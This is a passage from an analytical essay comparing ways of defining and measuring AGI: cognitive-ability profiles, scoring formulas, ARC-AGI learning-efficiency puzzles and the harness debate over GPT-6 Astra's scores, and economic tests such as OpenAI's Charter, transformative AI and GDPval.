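| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
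| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's 30-point gain came mostly from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model scored anything for storing new long-term memories. Such a model's internal settings stay fixed after training, so it learns nothing lasting from its conversations. GPT-5 also scored zero on some narrower abilities, including visual reasoning, adaptation, remembering sounds and avoiding hallucination.

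Users make up for a model's missing memory by pasting a whole software project into its context window, the text it can take in at once, and for its hallucinations by connecting it to a search engine. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions". It argues that they make a system look more general than it is, and that pasting in text stops working for tasks whose context builds up over weeks.

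No 2026 model has an official score. A copy of the *A Definition of AGI* website from 19 August 2026 lists results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, reported by ARC Prize, suggest that the reasoning part of the profile has changed. Later models had made patchy progress on hallucination when *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* described a test that penalises wrong answers. Only five models scored above zero. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 13, but companies have released several stronger models since. The 57 per cent figure is not a reliable measure of current models, but adding up results from unrelated benchmarks wouldn't give a sound replacement.

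Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, has forecast how long it will take to close the remaining gap. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected mostly business-as-usual research and engineering to be enough. The exception was long-term storage, which they thought required a breakthrough, as ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* (a news report headlined "AGI is coming in 2028") explains. Khoja put the chance of a score of at least 95 at 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. When he later shared the essay again, he said newer models had made him more confident in those numbers.

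### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* came two years before Hendrycks's definition and has a simpler structure. It is a grid with percentile levels from "Competent" to "Superhuman" on one side and columns for narrow and general systems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues liken it to the numbered levels of automation for cars. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go, is a "Virtuoso" in the narrow column. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* notes that the general systems of about 2024 had reached only "Emerging", the level below "Competent".

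The grid grades performance finely but classes a system's breadth only as narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* recounts that later researchers criticised this and proposed five grades of generality instead. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between the two, for systems that handle complex tasks in several fields.

DeepMind returned to the question of measurement in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which describes ten cognitive faculties:

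- perception
- generation, which includes producing text, speech and movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, meaning knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition

The last two items on DeepMind's list combine several of the others. Hendrycks's list also has ten items, but the two lists only partly overlap. Speed is worth a tenth of Hendrycks's score, but DeepMind would measure it separately because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as thought. DeepMind lists learning, metacognition and social cognition as separate items, while Hendrycks's list spreads social skills across knowledge, vision and reasoning. Both groups drew on research into the human mind but divided it differently, which is a reason to be cautious about treating either list as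 a discovery of how the mind is actually divided.

DeepMind proposes testing a system in three stages. Testers would first give it many tasks for each faculty. They would keep the tasks secret, vary their format and difficulty, and have an independent party check the tasks and results. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty and publish the ten results as a profile with a statement of uncertainty.

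The human sample is a big improvement on pass marks borrowed from exams and datasets. But *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* wrongly says that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. Such a system beats at least half the people on each faculty, but they may be different people each time. Suppose human scores follow a normal distribution and scores on every pair of faculties have a correlation of 0.5, a plausible figure for human abilities. Then only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten, so this is a much higher standard than being a typical person. It is still much lower than being able to replace anybody, since ten people in eleven would do better on at least one faculty than a system exactly at the median on all ten.

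The proposal is still a plan, and its published profiles show hypothetical systems. DeepMind says good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese article on what AGI's arrival would mean, reports that DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle have offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of five poorly covered abilities.

### Turning ten scores into one

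DeepMind does not combine its profile into a single score. Hendrycks and his co-authors add up their ten scores for convenience, but the same system can be nearly AGI or far from it depending on the formula used to combine them. A system that scores 100 per cent on nine abilities and zero on the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90 per cent. Its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero, and so is its minimum.

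*A Definition of AGI* notes that a system with a score of 90 and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it, and therefore recommends publishing the profile alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different average. He argues that an ordinary mean lets brilliance at one thing pay for helplessness at another, whereas a weak memory holds back everything that relies on it. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*:

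M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Fourati calculates the result for every *p* between −1 and 1 and takes the average of the whole curve. GPT-4 gets 7 per cent and GPT-5 gets 24. (His inputs give GPT-5 an ordinary mean of 58, one point above the published total.)

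Fourati is right that weaknesses can cancel strengths, but the new number has a technical flaw. A single zero would reduce every mean with *p* at or below 0 to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one in a million. With that floor, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16. Without it the mean would be 0, and with a floor of one in a hundred it would be about 39. No test with a few dozen questions can distinguish an ability of one in a million from one in a hundred, yet the choice between those two floors changes the result by more than 20 points.

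The formula also makes the overall score depend heavily on the worst ability. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent on long-term storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary mean rises by three points, but its geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55. He regards this sensitivity as a merit because it draws attention to the bottleneck. The increase seems too large as a measure of progress, since the new system would still be bad at remembering things.

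Another approach sets a minimum for every ability instead of averaging across them. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes a system's worst result within each family of abilities and requires every family to clear its own threshold. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets similar numerical thresholds for properties such as autonomy and generality. For a yes-or-no decision, I think thresholds are better than any average, because they can be set at a level that a test can detect and anyone can see which one a system failed.

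*A Definition of AGI* sets the threshold for AGI at 100 per cent, so the choice of average does not affect it. No ability can score above 100, which means that each of these averages reaches 100 only when all ten abilities do. The problem arises when somebody accepts a lower total, such as Khoja's 95, which a system could reach while failing half of long-term storage.

Equal weights are open to a similar complaint, and *A Definition of AGI* admits that other weightings would be reasonable. Keeping a beat is worth one point, the same as working out an unstated rule. Splitting long-term memory in two also doubled its weight. If the researchers had kept CHC's divisions, with one ability for long-term memory and two each for knowledge and speed, GPT-5 would have scored about 61, assuming it did equally well on both knowledge abilities and on both speed abilities. Doubling the weight of long-term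 storage would instead give it 52. The weights are arbitrary, but reasonable changes to them move the total by only a few points, compared with the 30 that separate the two models. Such changes could easily reverse the order of two systems with close scores.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

IQ tests work on people partly because someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, so a psychologist can use a limited number of questions to draw conclusions about many abilities they didn't test. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes IQ tests as a kind of summary of loosely related tasks, and quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as saying, "We're building alien beings."

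If two adults have read about the same amount, the one who scores higher on a vocabulary test was probably better at working out the meanings of words from context. A language model has been trained on so much text that it would know nearly every word even if it reasoned poorly, so its score is little evidence of its reasoning ability.

GPT-5's profile supports this objection. A person who earned full marks in mathematics but kept no new memories from one day to the next would have a rare neurological condition, but this combination was normal for language models of that period. Testers therefore can't assume that a machine has the abilities that, in people, usually accompany the ones they tested. However, *A Definition of AGI* cites research from 2024 in which many AI abilities rose together with the amount of computing used in training. This might indicate something like general intelligence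 in machines, or only that bigger models are better at most things.

The best reply is to value the tasks for themselves rather than as evidence of hidden abilities. If a system can follow a film and recall it a week later, it has that capability however it works internally. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* takes this position and focuses on what a system accomplishes rather than how. It would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Some tools would still invalidate a test. For example, if a system looks up historical dates online, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

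Hendrycks and his co-authors can't adopt this reply so easily, because they want to detect underlying abilities and discount workarounds. Suppose an assistant keeps notes on every user and reads them before each conversation. It might do every task listed under long-term storage. DeepMind's approach would credit it, but a strict reader of *A Definition of AGI* could call the notes another contortion. The definition needs a clear rule for such cases, because long-term storage is the ability on which both tested models scored zero.

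Even if the tests are valid, a human profile may not cover everything that matters in a machine. DeepMind expects some human faculties to be irrelevant to AI, and notes that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with laser measurements. These differences matter less for a threshold defined by human breadth than for a full description of a machine, because a system with extra senses can still be worse than people at planning a week.

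### Why the score leaves out usefulness

Many people care about AGI because of its possible effects on jobs and profits, but a cognitive profile is, by design, little help in predicting either. *A Definition of AGI* argues that economic value is a poor sign of general intelligence, because narrow inventions such as the iPhone can be worth billions without being generally intelligent. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

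Keeping the two apart is sensible, because the usefulness of software that can only process invoices shouldn't count as evidence of breadth. But the separation limits what can be concluded from a score. DeepMind says that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work, and that companies must test a system on the actual job before they deploy it. A score of 57 doesn't mean that GPT-5 could do 57 per cent of an accountant's work, and even a future score of 100 wouldn't establish whether a system could replace an accountant.

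## Defining AGI by how efficiently a system learns new tasks

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that a test of general intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns tasks that neither it nor its developers prepared for. Chollet's reason is that developers can give a program any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge of it or supplying enough training data. The program may then be unable to do anything else. A chess grandmaster is almost certainly clever, because nobody is born knowing chess and it takes general ability to learn it that well, but the same reasoning fails for a chess program. On this view, no list of skills can define general intelligence, however long it is.

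His simplest example is a program that stores a huge number of game situations, each paired with a good move. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar one and uses that move. With enough data it could play any video game well. He thought the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

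This gives Chollet an answer to people who complain about the AI effect. In his view, critics were right to say that a chess program wasn't really thinking, because the intelligence belonged to the programmers who worked out how to make it play. He argues that skill at a single task doesn't prove intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new ones.

### Chollet's definition

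Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills, given four things:

- *Scope* is the set of tasks under consideration, each weighted by how much people value it.
- *Priors* are what the system already knows about a task before it starts to learn it. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task hardly counts.
- *Experience* is the relevant, new information that the system receives while practising.
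- *Generalisation difficulty* is how much the simplest program that handles the practice perfectly would have to change to handle the test.

As an example of the last one, suppose the practice data contains two numbers, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". If the test number is −0.1 and the right answer is "true", that rule fails. Copying the label of the nearest practice number, 0.15, works because it uses information that the shortest rule discards.

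For each task, the definition amounts to:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The overall score is a weighted average across the tasks. Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs 0.2 units of experience and the other needs 0.5. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 for the first and 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1 for the second, so the first is twice as intelligent on that task. A program that contained the whole answer from the start would score zero because it would have nothing left to generalise.

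The formula measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No general method can calculate that length, so the formula can't itself serve as a test, though it can guide one. Chollet offers it as a useful definition, not the only true one. The 2024 dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that our "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it.

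ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, turns the definition into a threshold by counting a system as AGI if it can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

### Three generations of puzzles

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test along with his definition. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or extend a diagonal line that bounces off obstacles. Every puzzle is different, and none requires language or schooling, only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that people seem to be born with.

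*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20 per cent until 2024. Contestants then began briefly retraining a model on each puzzle's examples, which raised the best result in that year's contest to 53.5 per cent. OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, passed 85 per cent at great expense.

The second version kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, so people needed about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. It stayed hard for AI systems for a much shorter time than the first version. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54 per cent for a system that the company Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

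| Test | Human results | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | One person solved 98% of the private puzzles | About 20% (2020 contest winner) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | At least two people solved every puzzle; estimates of the average range from 53% to 60% | About 3% (o3, April 2025) | 54% (Poetiq, late 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | At least two people finished every game | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

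*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, suggests that some of the progress on the first two came from targeted training rather than more efficient learning. Developers can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train it on the reasoning that succeeded. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours, but the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. The model had clearly been trained on ARC material, though this doesn't show how much that training raised its score.

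The third version has 135 small turn-based games in place of the grid puzzles. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time:

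level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and thinking time does not affect the score. An AI that finished every level but took 26 per cent more actions than the baseline would score about 63 per cent, so the score is not the share of games won. The Decoder, a news site, therefore warns against comparing these scores with those from the earlier versions.

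The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means only that at least two testers finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten testers finished one of the public games, but only two of 14 finished another. The human baseline is the median among those who completed a level, so it leaves out the people who got stuck. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent. momom2, a forum user, accuses ARC Prize of rigging the metric to guarantee a high human score. That's too harsh, since a test of human-level learning should contain only games that some untrained people can finish. But "humans 100 per cent, AI under 1 per cent" compares the combined successes of a group with one system's average.

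### A test designed to be replaced

ARC Prize designs each version of its benchmark to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). According to TBPN Digest (2026), people can declare AGI when the foundation runs out of such gaps between humans and AI to test. When the foundation launched the third version, it had already started work on a fourth and had plans for a fifth.

No score on any one of these tests therefore counts as reaching AGI. AGI is reached when people can no longer find tasks that humans learn easily and AI doesn't. Introducing a new kind of test doesn't change that definition, because it is part of the search for such tasks.

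The foundation's record so far also suggests that it has kept its rule fixed while changing the contents of the tests. Two months before ARC-AGI-2 appeared, ARC Prize (2025) said that it would work on shrinking the gap between people and AI towards zero in future versions. When it changed the scoring of the third version in April 2026, it made the test slightly easier for machines by using the median human player as the baseline instead of the second-best.

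The weak part of the rule is the phrase "easy for humans". *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the 98 per cent human score on the first test was one person's actual result, but the 100 per cent on the second was not. It puts the real human figure on the second test at about 53 per cent. A gap between people and AI can persist partly because the tasks have become harder for everyone. The rule also depends on how hard designers search for gaps. They may find no new ones because they have run out of ideas, or, if they search for long enough, they may always find some odd task that people do better, even if AI beats people at nearly everything else.

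### Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the games it keeps for testing commercial models, using two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model had to carry information forward in notes it wrote itself. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own memory features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
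|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored higher with reasoning switched off under the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort under the Standard harness. The same cause may explain why, under the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. With reasoning off, it perhaps wrote out its working in its visible replies, which weren't discarded.

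In the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model works out how a game behaves, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even in games it could finish. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

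ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not prove AGI. It also reasons that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is complicated and open-ended.

ARC Prize's plans for its next test are harder to reconcile with its rule of testing what is easy for humans. The foundation is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. Few members of the public could do either in a 20-minute session. If the next version requires them, it will break that rule, and critics will have a good case that ARC Prize has moved the goalposts.

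### The model or the model with its software?

The argument about harnesses had begun in July with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the history, its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a large effect too.

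ARC Prize had good reason to want models tested without a harness, because a harness can contain the solution. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a variant of one public game without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one built by researchers at Duke University. The model scored zero with or without the harness on another game, which those researchers hadn't seen. ARC Prize also built its own "Human Intelligence Harness", putting in as much human know-how as it could, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists that harness at 95.3 per cent on the public games.

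The Provider Adapter is different because it supplies memory, not strategies for these games. Human testers could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The 99.9 per cent score therefore seems more relevant to the question in ARC Prize's definition of whether AI learns as efficiently as people do. The 62.7 per cent score is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including The Next Web's own, that compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, because Sol had used the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

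The Next Web also reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. If that harness contained no help with particular games, an older model already had most of the required ability and lacked only a good memory. ARC Prize's wording of the definition allows two readings, so Astra has passed this test if the memory counts as part of the system, but still falls short if AGI must be a property of the model alone.

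### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, keep the emphasis on learning but would drop the term AGI. They would replace it with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

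Goldfeder and colleagues object that human intelligence isn't general. They argue that Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and that ordinary software beats him. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited amounts of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

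They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and find that the well-known ones fail:

- Hendrycks's definition is inconsistent, because it treats the human range of abilities as general.
- Chollet's is inconsistent for the same reason, since he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.
- DeepMind's levels are infeasible, because no system with finite resources could perform so well at so much.
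- OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" is impossible to assess, because the list of tasks keeps growing.

(Their table includes OpenAI's sentence twice, once under the names of DeepMind's researchers, and finds a different fault each time.)

The inconsistency objection is mostly about the word "general", and a definition can be useful even if its name is poorly chosen. The infeasibility objection relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. But as Chollet had pointed out in 2019, that average gives equal weight to every problem, including vast numbers that never arise. The theorem doesn't rule out one system that can do everything people do.

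Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is also a poor threshold by Goldfeder and colleagues' own standards. It requires a system to outperform people at every human task, which is far more than matching one well-educated adult. They don't specify which tasks count as useful. They also set no time limit on learning, so a system that needed ten years to master each task would seem to qualify.

### Closed worlds and the missing cut-off

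In an ARC-AGI-3 game, nothing changes until the player acts, and there is always a way to win. A new hospital manager has to learn from colleagues who disagree, while the work changes and nobody can say exactly what success would be. Chollet wrote that a good intelligence test should come with evidence of how well it predicts performance on real tasks. Without that evidence, Astra's result shows that it learns small, orderly games very well, but not whether it could learn to manage a hospital.

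Defenders of the tests can reply that failure is informative even if success isn't, because a machine that can't learn a game that people finish in about eight minutes surely isn't AGI. This argument is persuasive only when the test conditions are fair, and Sol's score almost tripled when OpenAI changed how the model's memory worked.

It is also hard to decide which resource a system has to use efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions within the game, whereas Chollet's formula also counts the relevant knowledge a system starts with. Astra had already had an enormous amount of training, perhaps including many similar games, so it could match people in actions and still fall well behind them on Chollet's measure. People are also much cheaper. Astra's best run cost an average of about $340 per game over the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses.

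*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) observes that Chollet's definition makes general intelligence a matter of degree. ARC Prize sets the threshold at human efficiency, which is easy to understand but isn't a natural boundary. An AI that needed twice as much practice as a person would not count as AGI under that definition, even if it could eventually learn every job that people do.

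## Defining AGI by economic effect

*Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay on human-level AI, proposes asking whether an AI can hold down a job rather than whether it can think. A hospital hiring a manager would similarly want to know whether candidates could do the job, and would learn little about that from how well they play unfamiliar video games. People who define AGI by its economic effect turn the essay's question into a threshold. They think AGI matters because of what it would do to work, wages and growth, so they would rather measure those effects than rely on an exam or a puzzle to predict them.

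Supporters of economic definitions can also say that nobody can cheat on a test of economic effect. If training a model on bookkeeping leads businesses to stop hiring bookkeepers, the model can evidently keep books. Employers spend their own money, complain about bad work and bring new problems every week. This argument applies only to effects in the economy itself, because developers can train for a sample of work tasks as they can for any other benchmark.

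### From Nilsson's employment test to OpenAI's Charter

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". In the passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, a program passes if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI. He took his examples from a public list of job classifications, including financial examiner, computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He expected some colleagues to call the test far too difficult, and answered that humans do all of those jobs, so "human-level" must mean being able to do them. He was still presenting the test alongside the Turing test in lecture slides from 2008.

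His answer overlooks that no single human does all the jobs that humanity does. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, concedes this and suggests writing a standard list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. Hardly anyone could pass them all. But an unusually able person might pass nearly all of them after a lifetime of training in each, and a general AI that learned much faster could presumably train itself for one job after another.

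Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs, but later decided that it was enough for people to be able to automate them. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy-whip manufacturing did. This changed his test from one of adoption to one of feasibility, and later definitions include both kinds.

The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It dates from April 2018, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on it. The Charter is stricter than Nilsson, who asked only for acceptable work, because it requires systems to outperform people. It is also looser, because "most" leaves room for jobs that machines can't do. "Highly autonomous" rules out software that only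 makes a worker faster.

OpenAI's leaders have not always used this wording. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever explained the company's new legal structure and wrote "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems", which requires less independence. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI without reference to the economy, as systems "generally smarter than humans". A machine that works cheaply and without rest might meet the Charter's definition without being smarter than humans.

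The word "valuable" also makes it unclear whether unpaid work counts. If value means what somebody pays, a nanny's work counts and a parent's doesn't, even if they spend the day doing the same things. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that definitions of this kind reduce complicated social and scientific questions to an economic metric. Their objection is strong against making economic value the goal of AI research, but weaker against a threshold meant only to signal when the labour market is about to change.

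### Making money and getting hired

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a "modern Turing test" in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million (Fortune, *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, 2023). It must devise a product, write an online sales plan, find manufacturers and list the item for sale. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*, he called this ability "artificial capable intelligence" to focus attention on what a machine can do. Suleyman expected an AI to pass within two years, but that period ended in mid-2025 without a well-known demonstration.

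The podcaster Lex Fridman put a larger version to Jensen Huang in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Fridman asked about an AI able to start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, and that Huang said AGI had already been achieved. His March claim therefore came with a definition, unlike the one he made in September. (Profit has also appeared in a contract: Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, mention the $100 billion that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on.)

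Making money once is weak evidence of ability. If an AI trader or shopkeeper has a 1 per cent chance of multiplying its stake by ten, and 100 people each try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). People will hear about the successes but not the failures. Profit also depends on competitors. The first AI to find unmet demand for garden lamps might make a fortune, while the thousandth copy of the same AI makes nothing because the others already meet that demand. A fair test would average the returns from every attempt.

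In the interview *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, favours the "Economic Turing Test", which he says he didn't invent. An employer takes on an agent for a trial of one to three months. If the employer then decides to hire the agent, and it turns out to be a machine, it has passed for that role. To judge the whole economy, Mann would use a "market basket" of jobs, like the basket of goods used to measure inflation, and weight each job by money. He would call AI transformative once machines passed for about 50 per cent of the basket, though he says the exact figure doesn't matter much. Lenny's Newsletter, which published the interview, summarises him as expecting this by 2027 or 2028.

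A three-month trial is much harder to pass than an exam because the machine has to remember what the client said in the first week, notice its own mistakes and deal with colleagues who change their minds. But the test needs a rule about pay. Otherwise, an employer might keep a mediocre worker who charges a tenth of the usual rate, and the test would measure price as much as ability. Hiding the machine's identity also restricts the trial to remote work, so jobs such as nursing and roofing would need a different test.

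### Transformative AI

Mann took the term "transformative AI" from an older discussion. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it to guide the grants of Open Philanthropy, a funder that was deciding how much to spend on the risks of AI. Roughly, it means AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves so much to judgement, he gave a longer version that AI could meet in any of three ways:

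- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit with driving such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in the world in 2016, or more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It could itself be the main driver of such a transition, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

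Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* that most people who came across the short version of the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. The clause about jobs and wages is much easier to apply because it specifies a date, a share and a cost.

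Even so, counting jobs can lead to a different result from counting wages. Suppose there are ten workers in the world: six farmers who earn 1 unit each and four engineers who earn 6 each. An AI that can do only engineering covers 40 per cent of the jobs but 80 per cent of the pay (24 of 30 units). Karnofsky accepts either measure, so this AI would meet his definition. Someone worried about mass unemployment would probably prefer to count jobs.

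*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* considers a recent version with a higher share, in which AI could automate 90 per cent of the roles that existed in 2025, whether or not anyone uses it to do so.

| Proposal | What AI has to do | Which work | Feasible or in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, 2005 | Perform people's jobs acceptably | Listed jobs, including manual ones | In use at first, then feasible |
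| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Outperform humans at most of the work | "Economically valuable", no date | Not stated |
| Karnofsky, 2016 (jobs clause) | Do the tasks behind most jobs or over half of wages, at similar cost | Work of 2016 | Feasible |
| Suleyman, 2023 | Turn $100,000 into $1 million | Online retail | In use |
| Mann, 2025 | Win the job after a trial, for half the basket by money | Basket of jobs, no date | Feasible, as shown in trials |
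| 90% threshold | Automate 90% of roles | Work of 2025 | Feasible |

These proposals require different evidence. Researchers can test a system on samples of work, count the employers who use AI and the workers they no longer need, or look for faster economic growth. These three kinds of measurement currently give quite different results.

### Testing AI on samples of paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval*, published in September 2025, is the most direct attempt to test models on the work the Charter mentions. Its researchers chose 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy, based on total pay and whether most of the work happens on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the model's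 version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

At launch, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in just under 48 per cent of comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for its own GPT-5.2.

These percentages are not shares of jobs that AI can do. They are also tricky to compare with human performance, because ties count in the model's favour. If two equally good professionals tied in a fraction *t* of comparisons, each would win half of the rest, and so each would score

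(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

With ties in a tenth of cases, equal ability would mean a score of 55 per cent rather than 50. GPT-5.2 scored well above that and Opus 4.1 slightly below it. But *GDPval* gives the model a full description of the task and usually a single attempt, whereas a lawyer spends much of the day finding out what the client wants.

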